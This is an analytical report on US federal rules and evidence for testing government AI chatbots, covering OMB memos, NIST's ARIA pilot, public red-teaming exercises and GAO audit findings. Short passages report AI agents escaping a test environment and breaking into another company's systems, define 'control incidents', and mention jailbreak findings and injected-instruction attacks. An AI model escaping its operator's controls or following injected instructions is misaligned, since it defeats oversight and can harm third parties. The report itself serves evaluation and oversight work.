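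If the chatbot is high-impact, the agency must "develop pre-deployment testing" and prepare risk-reduction plans that reflect the outcomes it expects in real use and identify the expected benefits. M-25-21 does not specify how many tests to run, what failure rate is acceptable or who should do the testing. It drops the earlier encouragement to finish testing with a limited release. It calls for agencies to document possible effects on civil rights, but no longer to compare the AI's performance across demographic groups.

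The agency must also complete an impact assessment that states the expected benefit compared with existing agency processes. An A/B test would measure this benefit most directly, but the memo also accepts qualitative analysis. A reviewer in the agency who did not help develop the system must look for gaps in the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk.

After deployment, the agency must monitor the system, with testing and periodic human review where feasible. It must also plan how to reassess the system after a "significant modification", meaning an update that makes earlier evaluations misleading. Putting a new model behind the chatbot could easily count, because the old red-team results might no longer apply.

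Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the minimum practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely discontinue it.

### When the agency cannot see inside the system

Agencies often buy AI without getting access to its source code, model or data. M-25-21 requires them to test such AI in another way, for example by querying the service and observing the outputs, or by giving evaluation data to the vendor and obtaining the results. M-24-10 had given the same two examples.

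Both red teaming and A/B testing are possible under these conditions. A red-teamer can work by sending messages and reading the replies, and an A/B test mainly requires control over which claimants get which version. But some findings depend on access to the lookup service's logs, so the agency should write that access into the contract. It should also ask for a closed copy it can fill with invented records and a promise that the vendor will not change the model during a test.

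The Executive Office of the President's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, sets the rules for federal AI contracts. It replaced M-24-18 and applies to contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025 and to later extensions of older contracts. To the greatest extent practicable, agencies must test the products on offer before they choose one. Contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter.

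Vendors must give the agency enough access and time for an independent evaluation. The agency may instead let the vendor do the testing, but must watch it closely and require results detailed enough to verify or reproduce, if practicable. These provisions would cover a red-team exercise, but unlike M-24-18, they do not specifically mention red-team results.

The two current memos are hard to reconcile on test data. M-25-21 lets an agency give the vendor its evaluation data, while M-25-22 advises that the vendor not have access to the data used in independent evaluations. A vendor that has seen the test questions could train its model to answer them. The agency could send the vendor one set of questions and keep a similar set secret. If the chatbot did much better on the first set, the agency would have reason to distrust the vendor's results.

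M-25-22 also required the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, to plan public guides to buying AI and set up an online collection of advice and sample contract language for federal agencies. An agency that has worked out good terms for a red-team exercise could share them there.

### Waivers and pilots

A chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice, including pre-deployment testing, for a particular system. The officer must first assess that system and its setting, and find in writing that the practice would, on balance, leave people's safety or rights less protected or would unacceptably delay critical work. For example, if a flood leaves thousands of people in urgent need of emergency payments and only version B of the chatbot includes the new rules, the officer might decide that two weeks of testing would do more harm than the faults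 it could find.

The officer cannot delegate this decision, must confirm each year that the waiver is still valid, and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver and its justification, to the extent the law allows.

M-25-21 exempts a pilot of a proposed AI use from the minimum practices if the pilot is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable. When possible, it must also let people opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice. The agency must keep a central record of the certification but need not publish it.

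The exemption matters for A/B testing because a live test can look like a pilot. An agency launching its first chatbot could call a one-month trial on 5% of its traffic a pilot, even though hundreds of conversations might contain wrong advice. The memo sets no figure for "limited", and officials might decide that a red-team exercise beforehand was not practicable. Having the red team test a closed copy first would be safer and need not delay a small trial by much.

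The exemption fits version B less well. It covers pilots for a "proposed AI use case", but claimants already use the chatbot for the same purpose. An agency that tests an update this way should assume that the minimum practices apply. It could still follow the pilot conditions by inviting claimants to take part and randomising those who agreed. The comparison would be fair, but its results might not apply to claimants who declined.

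### Documents since April 2025

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST revise the AI Risk Management Framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. These changes would affect which harms organisations test for more than how they test. A red team that takes its list of harms from the framework may not test for those removed.

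In December 2025, OMB issued M-26-04, which tells agencies to require that the large language models they buy be truthful and ideologically neutral. A red team could find questions that produce slanted answers, but a few such answers would not show that the model is biased in one direction overall. To test for overall bias, the agency would need a representative set of questions and graders who could agree on what neutral means.

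NIST launched a platform called AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it grades models in selected areas using data available only to the evaluators. The platform is closer to a benchmark with secret questions than to red teaming or A/B testing. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for developers to train a model on them, but a good grade would not show how the model behaves inside the benefits chatbot.

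The Associated Press reported that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors on 29 September 2026. The accord concerns how the companies govern themselves and does not require any agency to conduct tests.

On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents that occur while organisations train or evaluate AI agents. The document's title uses "super intelligence" because a recent executive order directed agencies to use that term for AI in official communications (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). Readers looking for current federal guidance may need to search for both "AI" and "super intelligence".

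The practices address the kind of problem that occurred in July, when OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says organisations should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the controls around them. They should restrict agents' access to networks, be able to stop them quickly, and assess the risks before each training run and evaluation, as well as before each deployment.

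The document defines a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that undermine its operator's limits. An action that results from prompt injection counts as instructed, because an attacker asked for it. If a red-teamer tricked the benefits chatbot into sending out a record, that would be a security failure but not a control incident. If the agency's automated attacker left the closed copy without being told to and emailed a real claimant, that would probably be a control incident.

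NIST is also planning guidance on incidents after release. It may add a section on misuse and malfunction to its main guide to cybersecurity incident response, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. That would suit the benefits agency, since wrong advice from the chatbot can cost a claimant money even when nobody has attacked it.

### How the documents treat the two methods

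| Document | Standing | Red teaming | Randomised or other comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-24-10 (March 2024) | Bound agencies until April 2025 | Encouraged agencies to require results from vendors of generative AI | Encouraged pilots and limited releases |
| NIST AI 600-1, Appendix A (July 2024) | Voluntary | Defines it and describes four types | Counts "structured, randomized experiments" as field testing |
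| M-24-18 (September 2024) | Bound agencies until April 2025 | Made vendors of general-use generative AI document results | Told agencies to compare products before buying |
| Spring and Bawa for CISA (November 2024) | Advice | Treats it as a foundational part of evaluation | None |
| M-25-21 (April 2025) | Binds agencies | Not named | Asks for the expected benefit compared with existing processes |
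| M-25-22 (April 2025) | Binds agencies | Not named in the rules on testing | Tells agencies to test products before award |

Four of these six documents name red teaming. Only NIST's appendix describes a randomised experiment, and none of the six uses the term "A/B testing" in its provisions on testing. Federal AI policy has therefore promoted red teaming more than A/B testing. However, several of the documents call for evidence that an A/B test could supply, so the policy should not be read as discouraging such tests.

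The difference probably reflects the risks that the guidance was meant to address. Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 memos dealt with generative models that might produce dangerous or discriminatory content, and red teaming was already the usual way to look for such content. A/B testing came from efforts to improve websites. It also exposes the public to an unproven version, which an agency may find hard to defend.

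An agency that runs an A/B test may have to consider rules written for other purposes, such as the Paperwork Reduction Act, which generally requires OMB's approval before an agency asks ten or more members of the public the same questions. Grading conversations that claimants would have had anyway asks them nothing new, but an agency that wants to add a satisfaction survey at the end of each conversation should first check whether it needs approval. M-25-21 recommends customer feedback and direct usability testing as ways to consult the public.

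### Should agencies choose their own tests?

The current memos largely let agencies choose their tests. Under M-25-21, policies should contain "the minimum number of requirements necessary" for trustworthy use, and agencies should match their precautions to the risk. This flexibility is practical because the memo covers systems as different as benefits chatbots, facial recognition and traffic control. An A/B test might suit a chatbot, but few people would want to use one to try out an untested traffic-light controller. Red teaming by prompting works only on systems that accept prompts.

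A rule that named a method could also lead agencies to comply without testing seriously. If OMB required a red-team exercise for every high-impact system, an agency could meet the requirement by making a few weak attempts and reporting that it had found nothing. Spring and Bawa add that agencies can save time and money by using their existing software testing processes instead of building separate ones for AI.

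In *AI Red Teaming: Advancing Safe and Secure AI Systems* (2024), MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the government, recommended regular, continuous red teaming throughout the life of every AI system the government adopts. It argued that people will keep finding new vulnerabilities in both old and new systems, and that AI systems change with each update. It also pointed out that the government can influence private industry through what it buys. Vendors have a reason to produce red-team results if a large customer insists on seeing them.

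CSET's paper on improving red teaming notes that the administration's priorities shifted in 2025 from safety and risk towards innovation and infrastructure. CSET argues that red teaming remains fundamental to understanding what AI systems can do, whatever the policy. M-25-21 partly meets MITRE's concern by requiring continued monitoring, including of security, but it does not require anyone to test the system by attacking it.

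The weakness of the present rule is that very different amounts of evidence could satisfy it. One agency might have caseworkers grade 5,300 conversations with each version and have several skilled teams attack a closed copy. Another might ask its chatbot 20 questions and get 20 correct answers. A chatbot that gives wrong advice 4% of the time would get all 20 right 44% of the time. Both agencies could say they had done pre-deployment testing. The second agency's internal reviewer might object, but an official could still accept the risk and release the chatbot.

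OMB has good reason to let agencies choose their test methods, because no single test suits every system, but much less reason to let them choose how much to explain. It could leave the method open and require each agency to report which failures it looked for, how many independent attempts it made, and how high a failure rate its tests could have missed. The second agency would then have to report that its 20 correct answers were consistent with wrong advice in up to 14% of conversations, or about 28,000 a month.

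## What have federal agencies found when they tested AI systems?

Under current federal policy, agencies largely choose their own tests. In autumn 2024, NIST ran three kinds of test on the same applications in a pilot of its evaluation programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). The three kinds often gave conflicting results. Further evidence comes from public red-teaming exercises, NIST's work with AI companies, and a 2026 audit of how agencies buy AI.

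### The ARIA pilot

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven chatbots. Each chatbot had to perform at least one of three tasks: answering questions about a series without giving away the plot (TV Spoilers), suggesting food that suited the user's diet, allergies and budget (Meal Planner), and giving correct travel information (Pathfinder).

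NIST chose these tasks as harmless substitutes for more serious ones. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) explain in *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* that a plot ending can stand in for private data, so testers can practise extracting protected information without risking anyone's real data. The benefits agency's made-up case records serve the same purpose. But an abusive former partner may try much harder to get an address than a volunteer tries to get a plot ending, and a TV guide has no login or case database to attack. The agency therefore can't use the pilot's results to determine how often its own chatbot would disclose a record.

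Each application went through three levels of testing. At the first level, model testing, a script sent it prepared prompts, with only three for television, eight for meals and five for travel. NIST assumed that developers had already tested their applications thoroughly, so it meant this level only to confirm that the applications worked as claimed. At the second level, red-teamers tried to make the applications break their rules. At the third, field testers used them for ordinary purposes, such as planning a trip, and then filled in a questionnaire. NIST's *ARIA Field Tester Orientation* told them to behave as they normally would. NIST planned to recruit federal government volunteers, who may use chatbots differently from the general public.

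NIST called the applications' rules "guardrails". These are unrelated to the guardrail metrics in an A/B test. An application violated a guardrail if it released forbidden information or withheld permitted information, so a chatbot couldn't pass by refusing every question. For example, a red-teamer could succeed by getting the TV chatbot to refuse to name other shows the actors had been in. The benefits agency could adopt this definition, but should count the two kinds of violation separately, because revealing a stranger's address is much worse than refusing to say when a payment is due.

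### How NIST scored the applications

Seven annotators made 1,582 judgements about 508 conversations. NIST reports 741 uncalibrated answers to the question of whether a guardrail had been violated. Of these, 25% were yes, 60% were no, and 15% were from annotators who could not tell. In a smaller, calibrated set of 267 answers, 18% were yes.

These percentages do not estimate failure rates in ordinary use, because they combine scripted, hostile and ordinary conversations. But they suggest that conversations can be hard to grade even when they are about television, recipes or travel. The benefits agency should expect at least as much trouble grading eligibility advice, and should decide beforehand what to do when a grader can't decide.

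NIST combined the annotators' judgements with the testers' questionnaires to give each application a risk score from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. The pilot scored only one kind of risk, which was that an application would be unreliable or unfit for its intended use. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, call the method a "measurement tree", because it combines individual answers in stages, like twigs joining into branches:

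1. Combine all the answers to each question.
2. Combine the questions into one score from the annotators and another from the testers.
3. Average those two scores to get a score for the testing level.
4. Take the highest of the three levels as the application's overall score.

Most steps combine scores using the mean, but some steps in field testing use the median. Model testing has no scores from testers because a script sent the prompts.

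The meal planner's field-testing score was 2.80, the average of 3.56 from annotators and 2.03 from testers. It scored 3.39 in red teaming and 6.30 in model testing. Its overall score was the highest of the three, 6.30.

| Testing level | Travel application | TV application | Meal application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
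| Overall (the highest) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST published these scores as examples and warns against comparing the columns, because each covers a different application and task. Greenberg and colleagues add that the scores do not yet account for measurement uncertainty. The scores are based on ratings from 19 field testers and 51 red-teamers, and on annotations of 196 sessions.

Using the highest of the three levels' scores helps safety because a good result at one level cannot offset a bad one at another. However, it tends to exaggerate the risk when the scores are noisy. If an application's true score is 3 at every level and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest of the three measurements will average about 3.8. A level with much less data than the others will have a more variable score, so its score will be the highest more often than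 it should be.

The choice between mean and median also affects the scores. For the TV application, the field testers' five questions had scores of 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0. NIST used the median (5.00) rather than the mean (3.33). If it had used the mean at that step, the field-testing score would have been about 3.46 instead of 4.29. Red teaming would then have been the level with the worst score, and the overall score would have fallen to 3.55. An agency that plans to use such a score should choose the formula before it sees the data, as it would choose the main measure of an A/B test.

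### Where the three levels disagreed

Each application got its worst (highest) score from a different method: red teaming for travel, field testing for television and model testing for meals. If NIST had used only one method, it would have missed the worst score for two of the three applications.

The meal planner had the largest gap. Annotators gave its basic functionality a risk score of 9.00 in model testing but only 1.88 in field testing. Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why the annotators' view of model testing differed from the users' view of field testing. Users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the application may have handled single automated prompts poorly, or the prompts may not have resembled real use.

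The annotators' scores are evidence against the first reason, because the annotators also read the field-testing conversations and found far fewer problems there than in model testing. The prompts are a more likely cause. One expresses surprise that the ingredients don't include cheese, which makes sense only as a reply to a recipe. If the script sent such prompts on their own, even a good meal planner might have answered badly. Greenberg and colleagues also acknowledge that the sample was small, so chance could explain part of the gap.

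The travel application had the opposite pattern. It did very well on the five scripted prompts, with a score of 0.72, but worse with people. An agency that saw only the scripted result might have concluded that the application had almost no problems. Testing the benefits chatbot with 20 straightforward questions could give the same false impression.

Field testers rated the TV application 5.00, the middle of the scale, for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, and did not give it the worst possible rating on any question. They reported no spoilers, and the risk score for that question was 0. Annotators, however, gave the field testing level a score of 3.26 for guardrail violations. The testers may have missed some spoilers, or the annotators may have counted cases in which the chatbot withheld information it should have given. The second explanation would fit the middling completeness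 ratings.

This gap between what users notice and what graders find is a further reason for the benefits agency not to rely on claimants' ratings.

### How close the pilot came to an A/B test

The published scores did not come from an A/B test, because they do not compare two versions of an application on the same task. Randomly assigning testers would not have changed this. The plan also stated that ARIA was not a comparative test to find the best model.

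The plan still included some of the conditions for a fair comparison. Every application would use the same interface, and testers would not know which application they were using. Each application had to start every session from the same state and could not learn from earlier sessions.

NIST would have needed two applications for the same task, random assignment and many more people to turn the field test into an A/B test. If it had split the 19 field testers into groups of ten and nine, and their scores on the 10-point scale had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the test would have had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was more than 3 points. Most of the gaps between levels in the table are smaller than that. NIST expected later evaluations to involve thousands of field testers.

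Even a large test of this kind would not measure what testers did afterwards. The questionnaire asked how likely they were to watch the show, cook the meal or take the trip, but NIST did not plan to check whether they did. A similar test of the benefits chatbot could record whether people intended to claim, while a live A/B test could track them until they were paid or refused.

The pilot was most useful as a trial of the methods. NIST ran it on applications from 2024, so its scores are weak evidence about the chatbots an agency could buy now. In September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which describes the components of this kind of evaluation for other organisations.

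### Red teaming open to the public

The red-teamers in the ARIA pilot came from an event that any adult living in the United States could join online. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes this event and two later exercises. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises AI evaluations, ran the event with NIST in September and October 2024. It was a capture-the-flag contest, in which participants score points for completing set attacks. The organisers enrolled 457 people and asked them to cause as many violations as possible in three language models.

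Enrolment is a poor guide to how much testing took place. Greenberg and colleagues' scores include the perceptions of 51 red-teamers, about a ninth of those enrolled. An agency that reads about a public exercise should ask how many people made serious attempts and how many they made.

The second exercise took place in person at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security, in October 2024. Four organisations submitted office software that used generative AI, including tools that made videos from text or answered questions about documents. The organisers chose red-teamers from the 30 highest scorers in the online event and divided them into two teams. The teams attacked the software under six categories from the list of risks in NIST AI 600-1, the voluntary guidance on generative AI, and judged how useful the list was for planning attacks.

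Choosing the best performers made the second exercise a stronger test but the team less representative of the public. An agency could do the same by holding an open qualifying round on its closed copy and inviting the most successful testers back for a longer campaign.

Kennedy and colleagues argue that the members of companies' own red teams can be too similar in background, may not be independent enough, and tend to look for harms that developers have defined. They add that general lists of risks are hard to apply to a particular setting. A public exercise could help with both problems by bringing in people with different experience. At the benefits agency, someone who has claimed after a divorce might ask a question that neither a security expert nor a caseworker would think of.

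Their claim that the approach gives meaningful results is harder to assess, because the paper reports no success rates for the three exercises and does not compare a public team with a company's own team on the same system. Several of its authors also work for Humane Intelligence. The third exercise, on cultural bias across nine Asian and Pacific countries, did give Singapore's government data for building new benchmarks.

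### The findings NIST did not publish

The Decoder's article *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that around 40 researchers in the CAMLIS exercise found 139 new ways to get past the systems' safeguards in two days. Kennedy and colleagues describe a smaller group, and neither account explains the difference.

A count of 139 shows that the systems had many weaknesses, but not how easily an attacker could exploit them or how many were serious. If the teams made 500 attempts, more than a quarter exposed a new weakness. If they made 50,000, about one in 360 did.

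The report on the exercise never appeared. A participant's blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), confirms this and says the report was due in January 2025, when the administration changed. The Decoder says the reasons were reportedly political. The timing fits that explanation but does not prove it.

Whatever the reason, other agencies could not use the findings. A count or success rate would have been of limited use to the benefits agency, because its chatbot was not among the systems tested. Descriptions of the attacks would have helped much more. If one attack worked by hiding instructions in a document, for example, the agency could have tried the same thing with a letter in a case file. Withholding such details until the vendors had fixed the faults would be reasonable, but if the details are never released, each agency has to discover the same attacks for itself.

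### Tests of leading companies' models

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, works with developers to test their most capable models. CyberScoop reports that CAISI's work on ChatGPT covered cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and other national security subjects. OpenAI and NIST later extended the work to red teaming OpenAI's agents. OpenAI says the work with NIST revealed two novel vulnerabilities.

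OpenAI already had a selected group of red-teamers looking for faults in its products, so the new findings are some evidence that government testers can add to a developer's own work. However, OpenAI reported the findings itself, and it has an interest in presenting the partnership as a success.

CAISI has also used open competition. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes working with partners including Gray Swan, whose platform hosted the AI agent contests described earlier. CAISI values these competitions because participants keep developing new attacks, which tests how well a system withstands attackers who adapt.

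An agency can use CAISI's findings to choose a model, but it still has to test its own system, because faults such as an unrestricted record lookup lie outside the model.

### What auditors found when agencies bought AI

*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examines 13 AI purchases at four agencies. The purchases range from a chatbot for maintaining buildings to software for finding military targets. GAO picked them for their variety, so they do not show how common any problem is across the government. Its auditors reviewed contracts and interviewed officials at the four agencies and at the Department of Commerce, which includes NIST, but did not test the systems.

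Officials at all five agencies said they had trouble deciding how to test AI before and after buying it. NIST officials told GAO that no well-defined, universal tests exist, because AI services vary so much. Officials at all five also said they had too little access to experts. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), staff buying a system to help assess benefit claims struggled to write good criteria for choosing a vendor because they lacked technical expertise. The benefits agency could have the same difficulty. Its caseworkers can recognize correct advice, but it also needs someone who knows how many conversations to grade and how to judge a vendor's claims about security.

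Some agencies' problems began with their contracts. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted a generative AI tool to help communities write disaster plans. To meet its deadlines, it used an existing contract, which did not let it require the vendor to do testing after the award to improve the tool. The military's Maven programme, which analyses images to identify possible targets, started without clear requirements, and officials found they could not hold vendors to account for what they delivered. They later added performance requirements. They also gave several vendors small contracts to try out their products before committing to larger ones.

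Trying several products in this way compares them, but GAO does not describe random assignment of users in any of the 13 purchases. The VA made the decision that most resembles the outcome of an A/B test. It tried a system called SoKat, which read veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts and alerted crisis responders. Officials decided that SoKat did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost, and retired it in January 2023 before it entered full use.

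GAO does not explain how the VA measured the improvement. One safe method would be a shadow test, in which both systems process the same survey answers while responders continue to act on the old system's alerts. Clinicians could then review the cases where the systems disagreed. A live A/B test would be harder to justify, because a veteran whose answers went to the worse system might not get help in time.

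The VA kept no record of what it had learned from SoKat, even though it was buying other AI systems for suicide prevention. FEMA made a similar omission with a system that assessed disaster damage from aerial images. Staff found that the model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They passed suggestions to the vendor but did not document them for colleagues who might use the same contract elsewhere. FEMA had retired the system by February 2026.

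A model that works well on houses in one state may do badly on houses in another. If staff record where a system failed, the next team can start its tests there.

GAO found that the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the VA and the General Services Administration (GSA) were not systematically collecting such lessons, because none of their policies required it. As a result, they were not ready to contribute to the online collection of advice that OMB had told GSA to set up. GAO recommended that all four change their policies, and they agreed. Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026.

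### GSA's testing on USAi

GSA runs USAi, a platform where federal employees can use chatbots from several companies. GSA officials told GAO that they repeatedly run a set of performance tests on the leading models to see whether new versions justify their prices, which are often much higher. They also planned to complete reliability tests before signing multiyear contracts.

In 2026, GSA announced that CAISI would help it evaluate advanced AI models. According to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*, CAISI will also help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks and run hands-on tests in real federal workflows. They also plan to write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. GSA did not answer FedScoop's questions about how it currently evaluates models, what standards it would apply, or whether it would publish the results.

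Unlike benchmarks, tests in real workflows could show how employees adapt to each model. To judge whether a more expensive version is worth its price, GSA would also need to compare it with the old one among similar users.

USAi would be a good place for a randomised test, since its users are government employees and a colleague would usually see a mistake before the public did. Suppose employees can use 60% of the old model's answers without major corrections, and GSA would pay the new model's higher price if it raised this to 63%. GSA would need about 4,100 independent tasks per group to have 80% power to detect the difference, by the formula used for the benefits chatbot. It would need more if it assigned whole offices to each model.

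GSA would also need a red team, because an employee who is happy with an answer may not notice that the model has exposed a confidential document. If GSA published its methods and the kinds of failure it found, the benefits agency could use them to plan its own tests. The agency would still have to run those tests on its own chatbot, with its own rules and records.
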